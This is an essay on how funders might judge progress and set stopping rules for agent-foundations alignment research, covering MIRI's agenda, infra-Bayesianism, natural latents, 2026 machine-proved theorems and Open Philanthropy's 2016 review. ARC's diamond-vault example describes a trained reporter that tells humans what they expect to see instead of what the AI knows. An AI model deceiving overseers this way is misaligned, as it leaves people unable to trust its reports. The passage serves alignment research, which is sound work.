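Kosoy divides the work into at least eighteen numbered directions, many with smaller parts, which makes progress easier to follow. Direction 3.2 concerned infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of reasoning with imprecise probabilities, and its goal was to find a measure of how hard a set of possible environments is to learn. A later note in the status report reads "We did even better" and points to a more general theory, which Kosoy and a co-author published in April 2025. A paper on simple repeated choices, unfinished when the status report was written, came out in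 May 2024.

Other recent papers seem to extend the list. In June 2025, Kosoy proposed a new version of a standard learning problem where the learner may give several answers at once. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page lists three more papers, from April, July and September 2026, that use ideas from the study of strings to predict sequences. Judging by their subject, they belong to the first key problem.

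Kosoy has closed at least one small item that the agenda named in advance, but none of the five key problems appears to be closed. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that progress had been pretty good for the hours worked, that no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole endeavour, and that most of the work still lay ahead. An outsider can confirm what happened to direction 3.2, but would find it much harder to judge how far that moved the agenda towards safe AI.

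### Three questions about a solution

For any solved subproblem, a funder can ask whether the researchers named it beforehand, whether solving it shortened the list of problems that remain, and whether leaving it unsolved would have held the agenda back.

Soares and Fallenstein named logical uncertainty beforehand, but they did not say what would count as solving it. They asked for a "satisfactory" way to assign probabilities to statements, and admitted that nobody yet knew which properties were desirable or even possible. Garrabrant and colleagues drew up their own list of seventeen desirable properties. Several came from earlier philosophers and mathematicians, some as far back as 1950, so the list was not simply chosen to fit the result. Still, a funder in 2014 could not have specified what the theorem had to achieve.

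Researchers can also make a success very likely by naming easy problems, or many problems. If an unsound agenda has a 15% chance of solving each problem, it will solve at least one out of six 62% of the time, and at least one out of fourteen 90% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein deliberately chose problems that people could make progress on right away. That is a sensible way to choose work, but it makes an early success weaker evidence for the agenda.

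Whether MIRI's list of fourteen problems got shorter depends on whether newly named gaps are added to it. "Logical Induction" removed two problems but named four gaps, of which only the one about false statements was already on the list. Adding the other three would bring the total to fifteen. Counting this way punishes candour, since the paper would have scored better by leaving those gaps out.

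Researchers can also shorten a list of problems by regrouping them. In 2018, Abram Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* grouped the field's problems under four headings instead of six. It put Vingean reflection, corrigibility and value learning under one heading and added a new topic. The new headings may well be better, but a funder who counted them would have mistaken the regrouping for progress. Two of Kosoy's five problems, about unobserved goals and the agent's place in the world, also correspond to problems that Soares and Fallenstein had listed in 2014, so anyone who added up the two lists would count them twice.

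MIRI gave two answers on whether an agenda would suffer if a problem went unsolved. In *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, Soares (2015) wrote that the problems "must be solved" before anyone can build reliably aligned AI smarter than people. In the agenda itself, Soares and Fallenstein claimed only that solutions would make the task easier. Most of the problems are still open after twelve years, which is alarming if they must be solved but may not matter much if solutions merely help.

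Kosoy's agenda, at least, would probably have gone on in much the same way without logical induction. One of Kosoy's directions is to design agents that learn about computations by choosing which programs to run. According to Kosoy, logical induction might turn out to be useful there, but it leaves several key questions unanswered. Its guarantees are about having accurate beliefs, not about achieving goals, and it gives no useful bound on how long learning takes. It also doesn't use what it has learned to improve the way it learns.

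Researchers can pass this test too easily by saying that everything matters. Kosoy argues that any fundamental question about intelligent agency is relevant to alignment. If an AI lacks some aspect of agency that we don't understand, it is probably too weak to protect humanity. If it has that aspect, nobody knows how the aspect works, so the AI is probably unaligned. This may be true, but then every solution passes, and the test can't end any agenda. A funder could instead ask for a later result that uses the solution, and for an explanation of what an engineer could do with that result.

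### Is finding the right question progress?

All three tests assume that researchers knew at the start which problems to list. Many theorists reply that finding the right question, which people at MIRI call deconfusion, is itself progress. On this view, redrawing the list may be the main achievement.

Soares and Fallenstein used chess to make an early version of this defence. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play in principle, by tracing the tree of possible moves and replies and working backwards from the outcomes. No computer can build the full tree, but programmers needed the idea before they could explain why any practical shortcut should work.

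An outsider can judge this case because Poe wrote the confused argument down, and anyone who has read Shannon can point to the step that fails. Theorists of agency could publish the arguments they can't yet resolve and later show which ones they have answered. Without such a record, a claim of deconfusion is hard to check, because people can feel less confused and still be wrong. The example doesn't help set a deadline, however, since Shannon wrote 114 years after Poe.

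In February 2026 Wyeth argued that "We are confused about agency" had become a sign of membership in the culture around MIRI, and that people used it to argue for delaying AI until the mathematics was done. Wyeth was about 65% confident that the statement was wrong. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists already share many concepts for describing agents. Agency may be like biological life, with some general principles, such as evolution, and a great variety of mechanisms. Wyeth therefore wanted researchers to name the particular confusions that matter for safety, such as what it would mean for an AI to have a knowledge base that people can read, or for one system to reliably let another correct it.

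Ngo replied that the phrase means that the present paradigm, on which an ideal agent maximises expected utility, has anomalies that point to a better one, not that the field has no paradigm. In Ngo's view, researchers should follow the clearest anomalies, whether or not they look relevant to a practical problem. If physicists before Einstein had settled for their many accurate equations for space and time and concentrated on immediate questions, they would have missed relativity.

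Wyeth answered that Einstein did begin with a specific problem, the constant speed of light. Expected utility works well for ideal agents, but Wyeth saw no reason to expect an equally elegant theory for agents with limited computing power. Wyeth added that making AI safe is more like landing on the moon than discovering relativity, because it has a particular goal. Ngo acknowledged that the objection assumed there was a clean new paradigm to find, and that their disagreement depended on whether there was one.

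Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, argued against Wyeth for a different reason. A sufficiently capable mind can change itself, so researchers can't rely on any of its properties until they know which parts will last. Wyeth still thought that studying what a mind is was the wrong way to learn what trust is. Nearly ten years after helping to solve a problem on the list, Benson-Tilsen had left alignment research and was pretty confident that everyone is confused about agency.

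Wyeth's proposal is easier for an outsider to score because researchers can name a confusion, say what would resolve it, and set a date. One reader suggested nuclear engineering as a standard. Before anyone builds a power station, an engineer can calculate its energy output and radiation and predict how it might fail. The reader wanted to be able to design an agent with properties as useful and measurable as those. A funder could ask for one such property and check whether a design has it. But researchers may name the wrong confusion, and a criterion based on it could then end a sound agenda.

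Ngo's advice gives a funder less guidance. An outsider can check that an anomaly is real. For instance, standard probability theory requires a reasoner to know every logical consequence of its beliefs, which people had recognised as a problem by 1950. Logical induction gave an answer in 2016, but it has not yet produced a new paradigm, and nobody can say whether ten years is a long time to wait for one. A funder who followed Ngo's advice could recognise success, but would have no date by which to judge that the work had failed.

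Another exchange under Wyeth's post suggests a rough measure that doesn't depend on who is right. A reader asked Wyeth which of about twenty things were agents. Wyeth said yes to a nematode worm, Amazon and AIXI, no to evolution, and "sort of" to a Solomonoff inductor. A funder could give several theorists the same list, have them answer separately, and repeat the exercise every few years with new examples. If their answers don't converge, they probably aren't becoming less confused about what an agent is. Convergence could mean that they have found the right concept, or only that they have been reading each other's posts.

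## What can a theorem show for or against an agenda?

A theorem is the only product of agent foundations that an outsider can fully check. A funder might therefore adopt two rules, both harder to apply than they sound: keep paying for an agenda as long as its researchers prove theorems, and stop if somebody proves that their goal is impossible.

A valid theorem may apply to nothing real, so you can't tell how much it supports an agenda without reading its assumptions and asking which could fail. Infra-Bayesianism and natural latents, two of the field's best-developed theories, are good examples to examine this way.

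### Infra-Bayesianism

An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete description of its environment, and shifts its confidence among them as it gets evidence. The usual guarantees for such agents assume that one of the hypotheses is true. But as Brittany Gelb explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), no agent can put every possible environment on its list. An agent can also hardly hold a complete description of a world bigger than itself. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to get guarantees for agents whose lists don't include the true hypothesis. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduces a second aim, which is to handle environments that can simulate the agent and treat it better or worse depending on what it will do.

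An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the environment and leave the rest open. In the simplest version, it is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent values each action by its lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set. Suppose a bet pays $1 if the next digit is a 1, and the agent knows only that the chance of a 1 is between 30% and 90%. The agent values the bet at 30 cents and would rather have a sure 40 cents. A Bayesian who treats every chance in that range as equally likely values the bet at 60 cents and would choose it over the 40 cents.

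An agent that always expected the worst would never do anything, since it might have a stroke in the next few seconds. Supporters reply that the agent spreads its confidence over several hypotheses and assumes the worst only about what they leave open, and that one of them can put a limit on the chance of a stroke. If the agent gives equal weight to "the chance of a 1 is at least 80%" and "the chance of a 1 is at least 10%", it values the bet at 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 45 cents and takes it over the sure 40 cents.

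Many of the theorems are guarantees about learning. Roughly, if one of the agent's partial descriptions is true, and the agent can recover from whatever it tries while it learns, in the long run it does about as well as anyone could be sure of doing given that description. For example, an agent that can learn that the chance is at least 80% will eventually average at least about 80 cents a bet, whatever determines the digits.

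This guarantee is useless if none of the descriptions is true, and nearly useless if the true ones are vague. For example, "The chance of a 1 is between 0 and 100%" is always true, but it guarantees a bettor nothing. The guarantee also doesn't cover an agent that can make a fatal mistake while learning, and many such mistakes are possible in the real world.

In February 2023 David Matolcsi, who had spent several months studying the theory, published a mostly critical review of it. Among other things, he doubted whether the theory would describe the systems people worry about, since the first AI systems able to end the world might not be very coherent, and real agents would at best approximate the infra-Bayesian ideal. Kosoy guessed that understanding the ideal would still give useful insights into the approximations. Their disagreement was not about whether the proofs were correct, and more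 theorems about ideal agents would not settle it. Settling it would require showing how far a real system is from the ideal and how much of the guarantee still holds for that system.

Theorems did help with a different criticism. Kosoy's 2021 extension of the theory, for agents that are part of the world they reason about, works only if the agent never minds an extra computation being run. The theory therefore can't express the preference of someone who thinks that a computer simulating a mind in agony would make the world worse. Critics could see this because the mathematics made the assumption explicit, whereas in an informal theory of agency it could have gone unnoticed for years. In April 2025, Marcus Ogren published a version of the theory that drops the assumption.

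### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, and assign them the same probabilities. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a hidden variable, or latent, but their latents may be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that anyone who knows Bob's latent could work out hers.

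Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium, and let Alice's latent be the temperature. It meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Once you know the temperature, the details of one chunk tell you nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂. You can measure the temperature in either chunk.

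A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation. They prove that Alice can be sure of the translation, whichever such latent Bob uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

The proof is short. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so Bob's latent must contain everything they have in common. Redundancy means that Alice's latent is something they have in common, so Bob's latent must determine it. For the other direction, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since mediation then holds trivially. Alice's guarantee covers both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine her latent on their own, which is redundancy.

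Natural latents don't always exist. Take two coins that each land heads half the time and match 90% of the time. Each coin alone would have to determine an exact natural latent with certainty. Only a constant meets that condition, and a constant can't explain why the coins match. The theorems also cover approximate natural latents, but here the approximations are poor. If Alice uses the first coin as her latent, mediation holds perfectly, but someone who sees only the second coin still lacks 0.47 of the latent's 1 bit of information. Larger samples help. In one of the paper's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median, and does it again. Unless the bias is very close to a half, the two medians will almost certainly agree.

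For AI safety, the result matters if the concepts people hope to find inside a machine, such as honesty or harm, are approximately natural latents over suitable observations. The theorem doesn't establish whether they are. It also requires Alice and Bob to agree in their predictions about X₁ and X₂. Such agreement is plausible for the temperature of a gas, but an AI much better than people at predicting human behavior would disagree with them about the observations that involve honesty. The theorem also guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it among billions of weights.

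Some of this can be measured, unlike infra-Bayesianism's distance from real systems. For a given concept, a researcher could choose the observations and estimate, in bits, how badly mediation and redundancy each fail. A funder could ask for one concept that matters to safety with both estimates below an agreed level by an agreed date. But the researchers might fail because they picked the wrong observations.

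### When machines write the proofs

Until this year, a hard theorem was at least evidence that capable people had thought the question worth months of their time. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems in mathematics. One of those problems was the unique games conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for most of her career. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released one a few hours later.

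That problem concerns two ways of turning a table of numbers into a single number. The determinant of the 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables work the same way, with one product for each way of picking one entry from every row and column, so a 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The determinant has a shortcut that needs only a few thousand steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains why many researchers saw this as preparation for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a quick method of finding them. In Valiant's version the variables can take many more values than 0 and 1, which gives mathematicians more tools.

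Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n table by addition and multiplication takes at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) steps, ignoring a constant in the exponent (Lance Fortnow, *VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026). This equals n^((log n)^(1/3)), so the power of n keeps rising, but very slowly, from 3 when n is 2²⁷ to 4 when n is 2⁶⁴. Both companies supplied versions for Lean, a proof assistant, so anyone with a computer can check the derivations.

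A theorem seems to be weaker evidence that an agenda is sound once AI can prove theorems, because AI can prove things about a bad definition as easily as about a good one. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a funder thinks an agenda has a 30% chance of being sound. If 60% of sound agendas and 30% of unsound ones would produce a substantial theorem within five years without AI, seeing one would raise the funder's estimate to 46%. If AI raises those shares to 95% and 90%, the same theorem would raise the estimate only to 31%.

 

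An exact open question, on the other hand, is now a much quicker test than it was. Researchers can take a conjecture their agenda depends on and have a machine look for a proof and a disproof at the same time. Popular conjectures do turn out to be false. Aaronson (2026) says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. An agenda that rested on it would have immediately lost that support.

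An AI system's failure to prove a conjecture is much weaker evidence. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, points out that OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it tried. If the system proves 10% of provable conjectures and no unprovable ones, a failed attempt lowers a 50% belief that a conjecture is provable only to 47%. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, argues that even ten years of failure by AI probably wouldn't show that known techniques can't solve a problem, because the machines may not have made every connection between parts of mathematics and the companies may have lost interest. However, a new conjecture about agents may be easier than a famous one because so few people have tried it, in which case failure would count for somewhat more.

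The main obstacle for agent foundations is a shortage of exact questions. A machine could work on Valiant's conjecture because Valiant had stated it precisely 47 years earlier. In March 2026, according to LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page, a user called Valentine asked about "AI for Agent Foundations etc.?". Wentworth has said his current plans would be much the same whether or not AI speeds up the research later, which makes sense if the hard part is still choosing definitions. But some questions in the field are nearly precise enough for a machine to work on, such as which sets of infra-Bayesian hypotheses an agent can learn.

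Lean can't check the choice of definitions either. Gasarch notes that somebody may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly and end up verifying a different theorem from the one they had in mind. Experts can compare the Lean statement of VP ≠ VNP with Valiant's, but there is no agreed statement to compare with a theorem about "agents" in general.

A theorem can also be proved before anyone understands the proof. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), humans appeared to understand almost none of OpenAI's proofs when it released them in October. Moshkovitz said the proof of the unique games conjecture read like the work of someone on psychedelics. This matters less if people only need to know that a conjecture is true, but theorists of agency mostly want to become less confused, and an unreadable proof doesn't help with that. The delay may be short, though, since Fortnow asked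 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a clearer version of the unique games proof and got one.

### Proving that a goal is impossible

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps, and people have spent decades trying to lower ω. Google DeepMind got it below 2.37117 in August 2026, and OpenAI got it to 2.25 in October. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch recalls having his own stopping rule. If nobody improved on 2.25 for a long time, perhaps 35 days at the current pace, that would suggest it was the best possible. It never occurred to him that anyone would prove 2.25 optimal, but OpenAI did so in November for computations built from arithmetic operations.

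A proof like this is far more useful to a funder than 35 days without a result, because it leaves no reason to spend a 36th day on the same goal. But it applies only to the goal as stated, and researchers can usually change the goal.

David Hilbert's programme is the famous example of an agenda blocked by a theorem. In the 1920s Hilbert wanted mathematicians to write all of mathematics as a formal system, then prove, by elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, that the system never leads to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Hilbert's elementary reasoning was supposed to be a small part of the system, so it can't prove the system's consistency either.

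Gödel noted at the time that even this result left a gap, because there might be elementary reasoning the system couldn't express. Few people now think this gap can save the programme as Hilbert stated it. But in 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic by allowing one stronger principle. He assigned each proof an ordinal, one of the numbers that continue the counting numbers past infinity, and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If such a proof existed, you could repeat this step for ever. But a descending sequence of ordinals always stops, so there is no such proof. The stronger principle, which goes beyond arithmetic, is that these sequences always stop.

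Gentzen's result doesn't give Hilbert the guarantee he wanted, since anyone who doubts arithmetic can also doubt the stronger principle the proof assumes. But it does show how much more you have to assume, and logicians have since worked this out for many other systems. A funder would have been right to stop in 1931 if the goal was Hilbert's original guarantee, but should probably have spent more if the goal was to understand what proofs can do.

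Agent foundations has a small result of the same type. In August 2023 two researchers wrote down formal requirements for a measure of how much optimisation a process does, and proved that no measure meets them all. How to measure optimisation is one of the questions on Altair's agenda. The researchers then discussed a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that relaxes one requirement. Relaxing a requirement may be a good way to continue, but it can also keep an agenda going after any number of impossibility results. Before the work starts, a funder could ask which requirements the researchers are willing to drop. If a proof rules out a requirement that the measure would be useless without, the work should end there.

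### Proving that a method cannot work

Researchers in complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need, have also proved limits on their own methods. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found the first such barrier in 1975 using oracles, imaginary devices that answer some class of questions in a single step. They showed that P = NP with one oracle available and P ≠ NP with another. Many arguments would work equally well whichever oracle you added, so they can't settle whether P = NP.

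The barrier is not evidence about the answer. Fortnow reports that in 2026 Adam Bouland and colleagues constructed an oracle that makes a known theorem fail. The theorem states that every problem a quantum computer can solve quickly belongs to a class called IP. It is true, but its usual proof does not work with every oracle.

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another barrier, which applies to what they called natural proofs. A natural proof would show that a function is hard to compute by identifying a property of it that is easy to test for, that most functions have, and that no easily computed function has. Anyone who found such a property could use it to tell the output of a pseudorandom generator from real randomness, and so break cryptography that most experts believe is secure. The barrier therefore depends on the unproved assumption that this cryptography is secure. Because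 of it, researchers turned away from a large family of methods, but they kept searching for a proof.

Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed geometric complexity theory as an approach to P versus NP, partly to find a method that avoids these barriers. It starts with the permanent and the determinant. If the permanent of a table could be written as the determinant of a slightly larger table, then a geometric object built from the permanent would fit inside one built from the determinant. Symmetry splits the functions on each object into standard building blocks. A block that occurs for the permanent but never for the determinant, called an occurrence obstruction, would prove that the first object doesn't fit inside the second.

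In 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that no occurrence obstructions exist once the determinant's table is larger than about the 25th power of the permanent's. These obstructions therefore can't show that the determinant's table must grow faster than every power of n, which was the goal. The result ruled out the simplest approach, but researchers could still compare how many times each block occurs, and the programme continued.

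The 2026 proofs reached the programme's first target without using its methods. According to Fortnow, Anthropic's paper contains essentially no algebraic geometry. It splits the problem into two cases, and deals with one by an argument about rank and the other by diagonalisation, the technique Georg Cantor used to prove that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. Aaronson thinks diagonalisation lets both companies' proofs avoid the natural-proofs barrier, but he can't yet explain how they avoid an algebraic version of the barrier about oracles. Complexity theorists had used diagonalisation since the 1960s and knew a great deal about its limits. A funder who gave up on it after 1975 would have dropped part of what eventually worked.

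The proofs' implications for geometric complexity theory are less clear, and Fortnow declined to guess. The known lower bound for the permanent is only slightly above polynomial, while the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the programme still has a large gap to work on. P versus NP is also still open. In the breakthrough model, the value of the first target has fallen to almost nothing and the value of the others hasn't changed. Nobody has shown that the programme would have failed to reach the first target, so we can't say whether stopping it in 2016 would have been a false kill.

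Even a major theorem may be only weak evidence about a related question. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. That increase multiplied his odds by about 1.26. These were casual estimates, but he has spent his career on such questions, and proving VP ≠ VNP had been a leading goal of his field since the late 1970s. A funder should be cautious about letting one theorem raise its odds on a whole theory of agency by a much larger factor.

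### Christiano's counterexamples

Theorists can sometimes rule out an idea long before they could prove anything about it. In 2021, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that year, described a way to do this without building anything. One person proposes an algorithm for training an AI system safely. Another tries to tell a plausible story in which the algorithm produces a system that works against its users. If the story holds up, they drop or repair the algorithm and start again.

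ARC's December 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may represent internally that the diamond is gone, but people watching the screen will think it is still there. ARC wanted to train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions using what the AI knows.

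The obvious method, training the reporter on cases where people know the right answer, can produce either of two reporters. The honest one translates what the AI knows, and the other predicts what a person watching the screen would say. They agree on every training case, because people are right in those cases, but they disagree about the stolen diamond. Training therefore gives the honest reporter no advantage. This argument takes only a few minutes to follow, and it is enough to reject the method as it stands.

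The report examines more elaborate proposals in the same way. One proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, but this could fail because a model of a human observer could be simpler than a translation of everything a powerful AI knows. When ARC offered prizes for new ideas in early 2022, it received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes, but none of the proposals solved the problem.

Because the method gives quick answers, it is the closest thing in theoretical alignment to an experiment that can fail. A proposal fails if a bad outcome is plausible, even if the outcome would be rare in practice, so the method must reject some algorithms that would have worked. Christiano accepted this because theorists can't tell in advance which plausible bad outcomes will happen. The method also lets through flawed algorithms when the person looking for a counterexample isn't imaginative enough. And it can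 rule out an algorithm but not a whole agenda, since there is always another algorithm to propose.

ARC has since tried to make its questions more exact. In February 2025 it published a conjecture about random reversible circuits that take 3n bits and return 3n bits. In such a circuit, about 2ⁿ of the inputs that end in n zeros should give outputs that also end in n zeros. With n = 10, that is about 1,000 inputs, and the chance of finding none is roughly e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so a circuit with none would be an enormous coincidence. ARC conjectured that whenever a circuit has none, there is a short explanation of why, which a computer can check quickly using a test that rejects nearly all ordinary random circuits.

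The conjecture matters to ARC because ARC hopes to find similar explanations for the behaviour of neural networks. Refuting the conjecture would seriously weaken that hope, and the conjecture is precise enough for a machine to work on. By late 2025 ARC had also set itself the more practical target of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would, with the same amount of computing. Researchers can measure how far a method falls short of that target, so experiments can test much of ARC's theoretical work.

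### A refutation of the whole field

None of these methods would end agent foundations itself. In *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026), Fernand0 complains that nothing the field has achieved makes its goal feel closer, and that people fail and then leave without a principled reason to give up.

Fernand0 would like to imitate Kant's argument about proofs of God's existence. Kant distinguished three concepts of God. One makes no reference to any universe, another defines God as the cause of a universe, and the last defines God as the purpose behind the order we see in ours. He argued that there were no others and that none had enough content to support a proof, so people should stop looking for one. To argue the same way against agent foundations, a critic would have to list every level at which one could define agency and show that the definition at each level has too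 little content to support the results its researchers want.

The post explains levels using the example of computation, which can mean what a Turing machine can do in principle, what falls into each complexity class, what anyone could feasibly compute in a universe like ours, or what a particular chip does. Fernand0 suggests finding an alignment strategy's level by asking how different the universe could be before the strategy stopped working. The post also splits agency into "inductors", which learn about the universe, and "interveners", which act on it. If the attempt at refutation failed, it might still reveal a level that nobody had tried.

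Fernand0 calls the list of concepts far from complete and doesn't see how anyone could be satisfied that it was complete. This is the main weakness of the proposal. People have proved that infinitely many possibilities all fail, but they first had to define the possibilities exactly. It took two thousand years to prove that ruler and compass can't trisect every angle. The proof works because each step with those tools amounts to solving a linear or quadratic equation, so they can only produce lengths whose simplest equation has a degree that is a power of 2. Trisecting a 60° angle requires a length that solves 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0, and the simplest equation for that length has degree 3. A reader of Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives another example, the eventual proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, which covers every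 possible arrangement.

No fixed set of permitted tools limits definitions of agency the way ruler and compass limit geometric constructions. A critic could use the no-alternatives argument again, citing years of searching that have turned up no further levels, but the argument is only as strong as the search. Agendas can also combine levels. Fernand0 doubts that one component could mix concepts from several levels, but allows that different components might belong on different ones. With five components and four levels, the critic would have to rule out all 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

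Anyone who says a definition has "too little content" must also say exactly what it can't prove. For Kant, that was the existence of God. Theorists of agency would have to name the theorem they hope to prove, for instance that any system meeting their definition will let its operators shut it down. A definition that holds in every possible universe can't by itself imply anything about the AI systems of 2030, but engineers can add facts about those systems as premises, just as they add measurements when they use geometry.

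A smaller version of the proposal, which doesn't require listing any levels, looks more practical. Given one definition, one target and an agreed set of extra premises, a critic could look for two systems that both satisfy the definition and premises, where one lets its operators shut it down and the other doesn't. If such a pair exists, nobody can prove the target from the definition and premises, and the researchers have to strengthen the definition or drop it.

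## Do expert review and adoption by others track an agenda's value?

Funders can't prove that a definition is worth having, so they rely on other people's judgment. They can pay experts to read the work or wait to see whether other researchers use it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, paid for a review of MIRI's work and published much of the record.

### What the reviewers thought

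MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months that it considered particularly noteworthy. They came mostly from newer staff, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an extra employee would add. Four were about logical uncertainty, including logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. The fifth was about software that reasons about its own proofs.

Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review papers on MIRI's agenda, and also asked four of its own technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The outsiders judged whether each paper was well argued, new, difficult and significant for its topic. The advisers judged how far it advanced the agenda and how much the risk from AI would fall with more work like it. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI grants, reviewed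 logical induction, after MIRI presented it in person. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows how much two experts can disagree about one paper, in this case on predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive later and later. One reviewer, a professor or student, thought any competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another thought a postdoc would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, and found gaps in the published one. They also disagreed about whether the problem was new. One knew of no other work on unbounded delays, while the other cited a 2013 theorem that already covered them.

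The paper on self-reasoning software did much better. Its outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because they didn't expect real AI systems to reason by proving theorems. In this adviser's view, a funder who used technical difficulty as a proxy for value would have funded the wrong work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had made a similar point to Open Philanthropy before the reviews. He expected the ideas that eventually make AI safe to be simple at their core and look obvious afterwards, and he thought MIRI's hardest proofs came where it was most confused.

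Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and roughly what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Most advisers did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

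That last judgement is more useful to a funder than the others because it has a condition and a date. Ten years later, every leading AI system uses deep learning. If the advisers were right about how deep learning affects the agenda's value, their judgement counts more heavily against the agenda now than it did in 2016.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. Several of its reasons for making the grant had little to do with MIRI's papers. MIRI had described the alignment problem early, it might draw more technical people into the field, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also thought its assessment might be wrong, since so few people were clearly qualified to make it.

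The grant came with something close to a kill criterion. Open Philanthropy expected to review it after two years and renew it only if it saw a stronger case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or "new positive impact along some other dimension". An organisation as active as MIRI was almost certain to have some impact along some dimension, so the last condition would probably have allowed renewal even if the research was unsound.

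### What MIRI had predicted

Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked MIRI's director, Nate Soares, to forecast the reviews. Soares published his forecasts and his replies to the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016).

| Paper | Soares's chance of a "good" outside review | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Software that reasons about its own proofs | 10% | A favourable review |
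| Inductive coherence | 20% | Two unenthusiastic reviews |
| Prediction with unbounded delays | 8% | Two unfavourable reviews |
| Optimal predictors (an unfinished draft by Kosoy) | 25% | Very mixed reviews |

MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have time for the long conversations it thought they needed. If so, poor reviews are almost no evidence against an agenda. Suppose a paper from a sound agenda has a 20% chance of a good review, and one from an unsound agenda has a 10% chance. If we start out 30% confident that an agenda is sound, a good review raises that to 46%, while any other review lowers it only to 28%. Expert enthusiasm is therefore another hard test, and its absence is a poor kill criterion.

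Soares defended the two papers on logical uncertainty more specifically. Inductive coherence makes probabilities respect logic, so that the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The paper on delays makes probabilities respect patterns, so that after enough digits of π a reasoner gives 3 and 5 the same chance of coming next. Soares thought neither paper was compelling alone, but valued them for showing that the simplest methods for doing these two things conflict, a problem logical induction then resolved.

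The adviser who reviewed inductive coherence nearly saw this. They doubted that the paper contained deep insights, but noted that MIRI was struggling to reconcile two notions of good reasoning, and could imagine something more exciting coming of it. They also thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the result. Open Philanthropy reviewed the papers one at a time, which made it hard for anyone to judge their purpose.

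Gregory Lewis, commenting on MIRI's 2016 fundraising post, thought the simpler and more plausible explanation was that the research wasn't very good. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and Lewis argued that if even they weren't convinced after so much effort, blaming misunderstanding made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". Soares accepted part of the blame. Halfway through the review, Dewey had written up what MIRI seemed to be claiming, and this revealed so many misunderstandings that Soares wished they had done it much earlier. But he also expected some gap in understanding, since MIRI had been thinking about these problems for over a decade.

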